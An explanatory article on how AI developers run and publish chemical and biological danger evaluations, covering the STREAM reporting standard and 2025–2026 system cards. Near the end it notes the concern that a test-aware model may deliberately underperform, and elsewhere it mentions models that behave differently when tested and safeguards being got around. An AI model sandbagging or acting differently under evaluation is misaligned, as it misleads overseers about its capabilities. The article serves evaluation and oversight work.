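# How AI companies publish the results of biological and chemical danger tests

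## Why companies test for biological and chemical risk, and why they publish

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Such a test is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. It checks whether a model has abilities that would help cause large-scale harm, including ones its developer didn't intend. Developers also run these evaluations for hacking and other dangers, but chemical and biological risk (ChemBio) is one of the areas where they come closest to agreeing on how much ability is too much. Most leading developers publish at least some of their results, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The results appear in a model report, the public document on a model's testing and safety, which companies usually call a system card or model card.

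The main worry is that a model that explains laboratory work correctly and patiently could give people who want to do harm some of the training they lack. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures expert concern, and there is less evidence from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases in which it had stopped users whose work could have supported bioweapons development. The company read them as a sign of serious dual-use research (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) by state actors of concern, and said they did not show an imminent threat. Bettelheim and Owens also report that researchers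 at six universities complained that developers of models built specifically for biology often release them without even basic safety assessments. The testing described here is therefore a custom of the companies that make general-purpose models, and much of the AI that biologists use is not covered by it.

### Four kinds of test

In a December 2024 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, grouped biological evaluations into three main methods: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies with human participants. The Forum counted agentic tests as benchmarks, but they deserve separate treatment because they measure what tasks a model can carry out, while most benchmarks measure what questions it can answer.

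A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored in the same way for every model. It is quick to repeat and lets readers compare this year's model with last year's. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a harmless example, Bio-Probe, which OpenAI used on its GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. For each result, the model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and with only 21 results, a modest gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

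A human uplift study is a trial that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. For example, sixty students might each write a plan for growing baker's yeast and measuring its growth. Half are randomly assigned to use internet search alone, and the other half use search plus the model. Graders mark the plans without knowing which tools each student had. If the search-only group averages 60 points out of 100 and the group with the model averages 70, the uplift is 10 points. The model might score 90 when it writes a plan by itself, but that score would not show how much it helps a beginner. Uplift studies can take place entirely on a screen or in a working laboratory.

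In expert red-teaming, specialists play the part of someone misusing the model and change their questions as they go. In a harmless example, a microbiologist might pose as a beginner whose yogurt will not set, follow the model's advice to see where it fails, and ask further questions wherever an answer seems too good. This method can find dangers that nobody thought to write a benchmark question about. But it depends on the judgement of a few people, so a second team might form a different impression.

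An agentic task gives the model a goal and some tools and leaves it to work through the steps. Turner's example, from the GPT-6.2 system card, is an exercise by a firm called Sequitur Research in which the model had to run a simulated laboratory workflow on three benign organisms, altering their DNA and then designing a way to check its own first findings. Simulating the work keeps the exercise safe but leaves some doubt about whether the results would be the same in a real laboratory.

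### From a test result to a model report

A company makes several choices between scoring a test and publishing a document about it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out an early plan for this process. In this plan, evaluation results feed into a risk assessment, the assessment informs or even binds decisions on training, release and security, and the developer then reports both the results and the assessment to outsiders.

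Before testing, the company has to decide which version of the model to test. Finished models come with safeguards against misuse. Some are model-level, trained into the model so that it refuses certain requests. Others are system-level, placed around the model, such as a filter that blocks a request before the model answers. Safeguards make the model's abilities harder to measure, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore run many biological tests before adding safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. They may also prepare a railfree variant, a version without biological safeguards for measuring underlying ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results from one.

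Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance with prompts, tools, training and computing power. This is called elicitation, and it can change the result a great deal. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it markedly better. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, that published reports often leave readers unable to tell which.

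A score also needs a comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the score that people with a stated level of expertise get on the same test. A model's score of 60 percent on a troubleshooting quiz is reassuring if undergraduates get 80 percent and alarming if professors get 50. A baseline sometimes lets a company rule out a capability, which means showing by a stated test result that the model lacks it. For example, a model that does worse than undergraduates on an easy multiple-choice test is unlikely to give expert help in the lab. Ruling in a capability, which means showing that the model has it, is usually harder because a good quiz score doesn't show that the model can give practical help.

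The company compares all this evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger protections. Anthropic has two for this field. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It put Claude Fable 5.1 on general release with strong biological safeguards and limited direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Releasing a model with looser safeguards to vetted users only is known as trusted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the next pair, at least, is a single underlying model under two names.

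Such verdicts can depend on earlier ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later the same month, it again settled on CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anyone disputing the later verdict therefore has to examine the evidence for the earlier one. A company can also act before it has settled the question. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the product as High (its threshold term) capability in biology and chemistry, and switched on the matching safeguards. That wording commits OpenAI to the safeguards but not to a finding that the product had crossed the threshold.

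The model report is the last step in this process, and it contains only what the company chose to keep from each earlier step. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, follows the usual layout. It gives each biological test its own entry, including open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and a troubleshooting benchmark, followed by sections on safeguards and access for vetted users.

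### How companies came to publish

Model reports began as a way to address concerns about fairness, not weapons. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2018 preprint published in final form in 2019, proposed a standard document to accompany a trained model. Users and regulators could use it to see how well the model worked for different groups of people and whether it suited a given purpose.

OpenAI acknowledged that proposal as an inspiration in its system card for GPT-4, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields ranging from chemistry and biorisk to law and education. The system card describes both an early version of the model with minimal safeguards and the released version. Red teamers put a set of weapons questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 cut the time they needed, in some cases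 by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to make a weapon, and that many answers were vague, impractical or wrong. It also acknowledged weaknesses in the exercise, such as drawing its experts largely from English-speaking Western countries. But the weapons section is a narrative that omits the number of questions, the number of testers and the average time saved, so readers in 2023 could learn roughly what OpenAI had seen but could not check its conclusions.

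Four months later, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies would publish a report for every significant new model, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted. The reports would include dangerous-capability evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company would decide what was responsible. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so, read literally, they required no report for a new model that merely matched GPT-4. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's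 *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced a further set of commitments by 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework explaining them, and in the extreme not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The Seoul text is weaker on test results than the 2023 commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, repeats the 2023 pledge to report capabilities and limitations but drops the mention of dangerous-capability evaluations. It also lets companies withhold information that would increase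 risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Both sets of commitments were voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring disclosure.

### What publication could achieve

The argument for publication, usually presented as a single case for transparency, contains at least four claims. It is more useful to consider them separately, because a given report can support one but not another.

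One argument for publishing is that it lets outsiders check what a company says about safety. The company that decides whether a model is safe to sell has also spent heavily on it and wants to sell it. Published evidence lets people without that interest check the reasoning. For example, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment of Anthropic's CB-2 verdict based on the public evidence. The reviewers observed that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from the May 2026 system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They could make this point only because Anthropic had described its tests in successive reports.

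Publication should also let outsiders correct flawed methods, though they need more detail for that than for checking a verdict. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluation as an emerging discipline with many known problems, which can improve through peer review and through organisations learning from one another. Their example is a public benchmark of questions on laboratory protocols, which OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers when it tested its o3 model. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, and the change may well have been an improvement. But scores on the two versions can't be compared, and outsiders can't judge the new version without a proper account of what changed. The best evidence that publication helps correct methods would be a case where a company changed a test because an outsider had found a fault in it.

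Another reason to publish, McCaslin and colleagues argue, is that thorough documentation gives governments and other outsiders the information they need to avoid reacting too little or too much. Too little caution can lead to a dangerous model being released with weak protections, while too much can cause medical researchers to lose a helpful model because of a frightening headline. Shevlane and colleagues warn of overtrust, in which people put so much faith in evaluation results that a risky model is released under a false sense of security. Publishing a pass without explaining the test's limits could therefore cause the underreaction that publication is supposed to prevent.

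The remaining claim is that publishing gives other people time to prepare defences. If scores climb towards expert level over several releases, governments and researchers can see the trend and start on better safeguards or defensive technology before the danger arrives. This depends on tests being comparable from one model to the next, since a single report published on the day of release gives very little warning.

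All four claims are stronger when a developer openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Shevlane and colleagues recommend continuous review after release, with the option to adjust or end a deployment at any time. A company has that option when it runs the model on its own computers, but loses it when it releases the weights, because anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall the copies. The filters on the company's servers no longer apply, and users can alter the model itself, including the refusals that the developer trained into it. If an evaluation underestimated the model, the developer cannot undo the release. For such models, outside scrutiny is therefore most useful before release, and the most relevant results are those for the model without its safeguards.

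McCaslin and colleagues support their case with bad precedents from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. The drug company Merck, by their account, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to heart risks. They also cite tobacco, asbestos and energy companies.

Of the two best-known cases, Vioxx better supports the argument for publication, because Merck held data that would have changed other people's decisions. At Volkswagen the test itself was the problem, and publishing the results would only have spread false numbers more widely. Shevlane and colleagues compare Volkswagen to a developer who trains a model to pass the evaluations. The remedy there is a test that the company does not control, for example one run by an independent evaluator, an outside organisation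 that uses its own methods. Neither case matches AI testing exactly. Merck's data concerned harm to actual patients, whereas a ChemBio evaluation estimates what a model might help someone do. Publishing all the Vioxx data would not have helped anyone make a weapon, but some details of a bioweapons test could. McCaslin and colleagues offer the precedents as a warning and do not accuse any AI company of a comparable deception. They do cite milder faults in AI reporting, such as giving results only for a model with its safeguards already on, which makes it look less dangerous than it may prove if someone gets past them.

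### Reasons to hold back

One argument against publishing is that true information can help someone do harm, a risk known as an information hazard. Shevlane and colleagues see this risk in test questions, which another developer could use as training material, and in elicitation techniques, which could work just as well for a malicious user. They see it even in bare results, and cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Published questions can also leak into the training data of later models, which then score well from memory, so the test no longer measures what they can do. Companies have commercial reasons for silence too. Elicitation methods may be trade secrets, and a rival who learns from a dangerous-capability score that it has fallen behind may cut its own safety work to catch up. Companies also write model reports on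 tight release schedules, which leads to errors, but that is as much a reason to delay a release as to shorten a report. The hazard and leakage arguments are strong for questions, model answers and elicitation recipes, but weak for details like the number of questions or who made up the human baseline. For sensitive details, the Frontier Model Forum has proposed tiers of disclosure, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation, in which the company shows the withheld material to an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then states publicly that it has seen the material and what it concluded.

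## The STREAM standard for reporting test results

To check a company's verdict on a model, a reader has to know how the company ran its tests. There was still no widely used standard for reporting them in August 2025, when McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The eight authors included staff from Stanford University, the AI governance research centre GovAI, and the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing companies' reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each expanded the checklist separately and then merged their drafts.

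The authors then consulted 23 outside experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, chosen for their experience with transparency standards, test design or research on misuse. The authors changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive to publish. Five people used a near-final version of the standard to grade two recent model reports, to see whether different readers would reach similar grades. The authors clarified the wording afterwards.

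Version 1 of STREAM covers only ChemBio benchmarks. It grades how fully a company reports a test, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. It has 28 criteria in six categories. Some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for software graders, so normally no more than 23 apply to any one test. Only information in the model report counts. For example, a company that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. STREAM has this rule so that readers have all the evidence in one document.

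### What a report must contain

The threat relevance category connects the test to a danger. Developers have to name the type of person they are worried about, the general kind of misuse, and the ability the test measures. They also have to explain how far a score could rule that ability in or out, and give a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. Without a sample, readers may mistake a test of recall for a test of practical skill. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which described a private 33-question test so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it required planning or only recall.

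Test construction and grading is the largest category. It covers the number of questions, the form of the answers, who wrote the answer key, and how they checked it. If people or an AI model graded written answers, the report should also describe the graders and how well they agreed. AI graders need particular care, because some give higher marks to models from their own family. Errors in the answer key can make models look less knowledgeable than they are. Scores on several public biology benchmarks have levelled off well below 100%, probably because of such errors.

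A test's answer format can hide progress. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picked a single answer. Readers of that report would have concluded that the new model was no better at this task. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its harder recommended version, where a model must find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI released its report.

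The elicitation criteria cover which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing limits the testers used. If a report doesn't say which safeguards were on, readers may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Testing only a version without safeguards can also mislead, because the training that removes them sometimes weakens a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions, and point to an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two ChemBio tests than the version without.

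STREAM requires companies to report a model's performance with suitable summary scores, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of times they ran the whole test. It says the average and the highest score will probably be the most useful in most cases. If a report gives only the average, a model that usually gives poor answers but occasionally gives an expert one looks harmless, even though a single good answer may be enough to do harm. Companies must also give results under different conditions, such as with and without extra tools, or state that they did not try any. Otherwise a company could run a test several ways and publish only the most reassuring result.

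A company that uses a human baseline needs to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, their scores, and how much time and help they had. Experts who are rushed or poorly paid may do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A company without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with its predecessors can make it seem less dangerous than it is, since each release can look like a small step even as the models overtake experts.

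Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. Even so, readers can learn much more about the risk from it than from a chart of Gemini models.

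The last category, interpretation, can appear once for the whole report. The company states its verdict on the model, which evidence counted most, and what results would have changed its mind. It also predicts how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. A company that releases the weights must add a prediction for the next 12 to 24 months. Finally, the company states how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone involved had notable doubts or disagreements. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the verdict was rushed or disputed.

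### Grades and attestations

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point if it also provides all or most of the full-credit details. For a human baseline, for example, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications, while full credit also requires an account of how the company recruited them. A report that describes the recruitment at length but omits the number of participants gets no points for that criterion. STREAM treats a report as adequate for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion, and gives half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

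Some details count only "where applicable", such as a known weakness in how well the test represents the threat. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has left out such a detail, so a high grade depends partly on the developer's honesty.

A company can withhold sensitive details without losing marks if a third party attests to those specific details. Suppose a company keeps its elicitation prompts secret because they would help people misuse the model. A government AI safety institute could read them and state that they were a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. A general statement that the institute had tested the model would not be enough.

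This arrangement protects dangerous information and still gives readers some assurance. But readers have to trust the institute's judgement, and other researchers can't look for faults that it missed. As a substitute for publication, attestation is therefore better suited to checking one company's claim than to improving testing methods across the field.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gives a new model a quiz on why harmless laboratory experiments fail, and reports only that the model scored 60%. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model is weak or strong. Each detail that STREAM requires makes the result easier to interpret.

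**The number of questions.** The quiz has 300 questions, and the model got 180 right. A different set of 300 similar questions would probably have given a slightly different score. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) ≈ 0.055

The shares of right and wrong answers, 0.6 and 0.4, determine how much the result varies from question to question, and more questions make the average more stable. The standard error is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ the number of questions), which is about 2.8 percentage points here. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.5 points, so the score is 60%, with a range of 54.5% to 65.5%. With only 30 questions, the margin would be about 17.5 points.

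This range describes how the model would do on similar questions in general. Its score on the quiz's 300 questions in this run was exactly 60%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can mix up different meanings of performance and misstate uncertainty. The margin leaves out other sources of error, such as mistakes in the answer key.

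Small differences between models need the same caution. If the company's previous model scored 56% on a separate set of 300 similar questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, so the four-point rise could easily be due to chance. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question could detect a smaller difference. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

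The quiz is multiple choice, with four options per question, so a model that guessed every answer at random would score about 25%. If a model could answer some questions and guessed the rest at random, a score of 60% would mean that it could answer about 47% of the questions without guessing. Guessing would not raise the score in this way if the model had to write its own answers.

For elicitation, the company tested a variant without guardrails, which answered every question. If it had tested the released version, and that version had refused 45 questions, the same 180 correct answers would have been 71% of the 255 questions attempted. The model's underlying ability could then be well above the reported 60%.

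Forty biology undergraduates took the same quiz with internet access and averaged 68%, eight points above the model, so the model now appears weaker than the average student. If the students' scores typically varied by 12 points around their average (the standard deviation), the margin of error on that gap is about 6.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten students, the margin would be over nine points, and the gap would no longer be convincing.

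Before testing, the company told an outside institute that it would treat a score clearly below the undergraduates' average as ruling out expert help with laboratory problems. It reasoned that the quiz is easier than fixing a real experiment. The model's whole range is below 68%, so the result meets this criterion. If the company had chosen the cut-off after seeing the score, readers could fairly suspect that it would have chosen a higher one for a stronger model.

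The original line now supports a definite conclusion, but only if the quiz is easier than the work it represents. Readers can judge whether it is if the report includes a sample question.

### Objections and replies

One objection to STREAM is that a complete report can describe a poor test. A report on the quiz above could earn full marks even if the questions had little to do with what a person misusing a model would need. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, but respond that a good report gives outsiders the information they need to recognise a bad test, and that nobody should use a STREAM grade to judge whether a model is safe. The reply is sound, but it relies on someone with the right expertise reading the report closely. A company could still advertise a high grade, and many people would take it to mean the model is safe.

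Version 1 also leaves out human uplift studies and red-teaming. The authors explain that these methods raise different reporting questions and that they lacked the capacity to cover everything at once. This gap matters more as benchmarks become less useful. The authors acknowledge that many benchmarks are nearly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum, while uplift studies can offer harder tests that are closer to the real risk.

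An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Researchers should report how they defined a "novice", how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also explain how they enforced the rules, since people in the group without AI can use a chatbot at home. In a shared laboratory, one person's mistake can spoil another's samples. The appendix cites the reporting rules for clinical trials as a model but has no criteria or grades.

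The standard could also add work for safety teams that are already short of time before a release. The STREAM paper argues that the standard mostly asks for descriptions of work a careful team has already done. Its authors wrote sample answers and found that many took only a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template, let companies report shared details once, and suggest that outside test providers fill in the parts they know best.

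A team can look up some of the details STREAM asks for, such as the number of questions or the answer format, in minutes. But recruiting a human baseline or registering a rule-out score in advance takes planning well before the report is due. STREAM reduces the burden by sometimes accepting an explanation in place of the work. For example, a developer that never compared its AI grader with human graders can get full credit for admitting this and briefly saying why. Full marks on that criterion are therefore not evidence that the grading was reliable.

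Graders can also disagree. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests. The team then settled differences in meetings, in a few cases by majority vote, and invited the companies to comment. All three team members had helped write STREAM, so other readers will probably disagree more often than they did, and small differences between two companies' grades should carry little weight.

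### What later guidance adds

STREAM was meant to be revised as testing methods improved, but no later version seems to have appeared. No AI company seems to have announced that it follows the standard. Other groups have since published guidance on matters that STREAM covers only briefly.

STREAM requires companies to state which safeguards were on during a test, but not how well those safeguards work, which often decides whether a capable model is safe to release. In June 2026 GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations. Companies would test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how easily people can get around them. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless questions, because a filter that blocks everything would prevent misuse but be useless to biologists.

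The proposal calls for a separate assessment of each major way a company offers a model. The same model may have strict filters in a public app and looser ones for vetted researchers, so a single result can't describe both. Companies would also explain how they strengthen safeguards as models improve and how they respond to newly discovered weaknesses. The report acknowledges that current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and miss other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a fuller framework for assessing these but is not yet a finished standard.

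International guidance has concentrated on how to run tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has nine countries and the European Union as members. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises what members agreed after meeting in San Diego in 2025. They agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately, explain their methods, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They also agreed that report templates help, but did not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

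The Network followed this in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It draws on a draft by the US standards institute, which had invited public comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record which settings they tried and rejected. It also tells them to report any case where a model states that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently than in ordinary use. STREAM has no criterion for reporting such cases. But the guide does not cover uplift studies, red-teaming or the interpretation of results.

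The guide's most demanding advice is to use 70–80% of the questions to develop the prompts and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well on a set of questions can end up with prompts that suit only those questions. In the 300-question example, reserving a quarter would leave 75 questions for the reported result, and the margin of error would double from 5.5 to about 11 points. The Network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says that a large test needs a smaller share of its questions for tuning. ChemBio tests are often small, however, so evaluators may have to choose between a fair score and a precise one.

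ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the company whose model they test. STREAM covers this only in part, through the affiliations of question writers and graders. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio follows in its own assessments, also addresses independence. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The security organisation NTI and Concordia AI have launched a working group on biological tests, made up of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

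*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system, released in June 2026, that collects published results for AI models in general and marks what is missing. Unlike STREAM, the system gives no grades, but it flags whether others could repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Policymakers can read the findings in plain language, and researchers can see the technical settings.

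The system covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers had supplied none. These figures depend on what the system could extract from leaderboards and other sources, so some developers may have published details that it missed. Such a tool can check thousands of results for missing settings, but an expert must still judge whether a ChemBio test resembles the threat it is meant to measure.

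## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reports compared, 2025 and 2026

Two months after STREAM appeared, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used it to grade three reports that companies had published that spring. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies did not have the published standard to follow.

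The graded reports were unusually detailed. The comparison was limited to public reports on leading models, one per company, from companies that had pledged to test for ChemBio risk. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about ChemBio tests to be worth grading. The grades therefore describe the industry's more open companies in spring 2025.

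### The 2025 grades

Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, and then the whole team settled the marks. The Gemini report had only one initial grader, for lack of time. The analysts recorded the passage that supported each judgement, and the team considered any objections from the companies before it finished.

Each criterion's mark is the best that any test in any of the reports earned. Eight criteria were fully met in at least one report, another eight were only ever partly met, and the remaining seven were not met in any report. The total is 23, not STREAM's full 28, because the count includes only one of the two sets of three grading criteria and leaves out the two criteria for tests without a human baseline.

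The combined result is better than the result for any single test a company published. OpenAI's best-reported test was a set of open-ended questions on laboratory protocols, which at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it (55%). Its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22 (36%). Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 (48%), for a selection from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on biology research. Google's best was 5 of 19 (26%), on two tests. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to matter when the grading involves this much judgement, but Google was clearly behind.

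An earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), also put Google behind Anthropic, rating the detail in Anthropic's biological and chemical testing as high and in Google's as moderate. It credited Anthropic with more than ten evaluations, including an uplift trial and expert red-teaming. STREAM covers neither method, so some of Anthropic's most realistic tests could not improve its STREAM grade.

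The two comparisons describe Google's baselines differently. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google had used human baselines, while Reed and colleagues found that Google's chart of results compared the model only with other Gemini models.

Companies also reported the same test differently. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. Reed and colleagues call such differences "low hanging fruit", because each company could improve its report by copying a rival's. Many of the missing details were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

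### Three results that readers could misread

The paper examines one result from each company. For Google, this is the chart without expert scores, which showed only that the new model was somewhat better than older ones. Readers could not see that it had caught up with specialists. Once Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, it was clear that none of the six tests could have ruled out a dangerous level of skill.

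OpenAI's example is the virology test, where o3 and o1 tied on the easier version but not on the harder version that SecureBio ran. They probably tied because both had reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI stated which format it used, but readers also needed to know that this format might hide a difference between strong models. In the same report, OpenAI very clearly explained a similar change to the protocol questions, which it had made open-ended.

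The example from Anthropic is its private 33-question test on biological weapons, which it described without giving a sample question. Anthropic had reasons for caution, since the subject is sensitive and published questions can leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can black out the sensitive parts of a question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and that publishing one question does little to spoil a whole test.

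This last problem is also the hardest to fix by copying a competitor, because no company had published a sample question. None had fully described its elicitation or said specifically which results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" for its tests in advance but used them internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain what combination of results would change its verdict.

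Companies may resist fixing such conditions in advance because the science is young and they want to weigh the evidence as a whole. The paper accepts this and asks only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a much higher risk than expected. A company could revise this set as it learns more, but it could not change it unnoticed after seeing the scores.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2

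The 2025 grades cover three reports from one spring, and the graders' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Eighteen months later, the tests have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, 2026, sorts the biological tests into those used to assess the company's High threshold, those used to assess the higher Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which results bear on which decision.

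OpenAI concluded that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, were High in this field. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, observes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly, on balance, on those for Critical. Mowshowitz was unsure how far to trust the lower scores, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

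Several of the new tests measure research ability. Besides Bio-Probe, the test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results, OpenAI introduced EUREKA-Bench, in which a model has to develop and implement a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, on subjects such as enzyme function and protein stability. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. OpenAI says it uses the test because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee.

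The simulated laboratory task from Sequitur Research is longer. According to the card, which Turner quotes, the work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI deserves credit for stating this. A strong result would be better evidence that the model could help a well-equipped institution than that it could help a beginner with little equipment.

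OpenAI also tried a new form of red-teaming, in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra about new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might when starting to look for ideas. OpenAI withheld the findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful information, but it quoted the overall verdict from the experts' internal report that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

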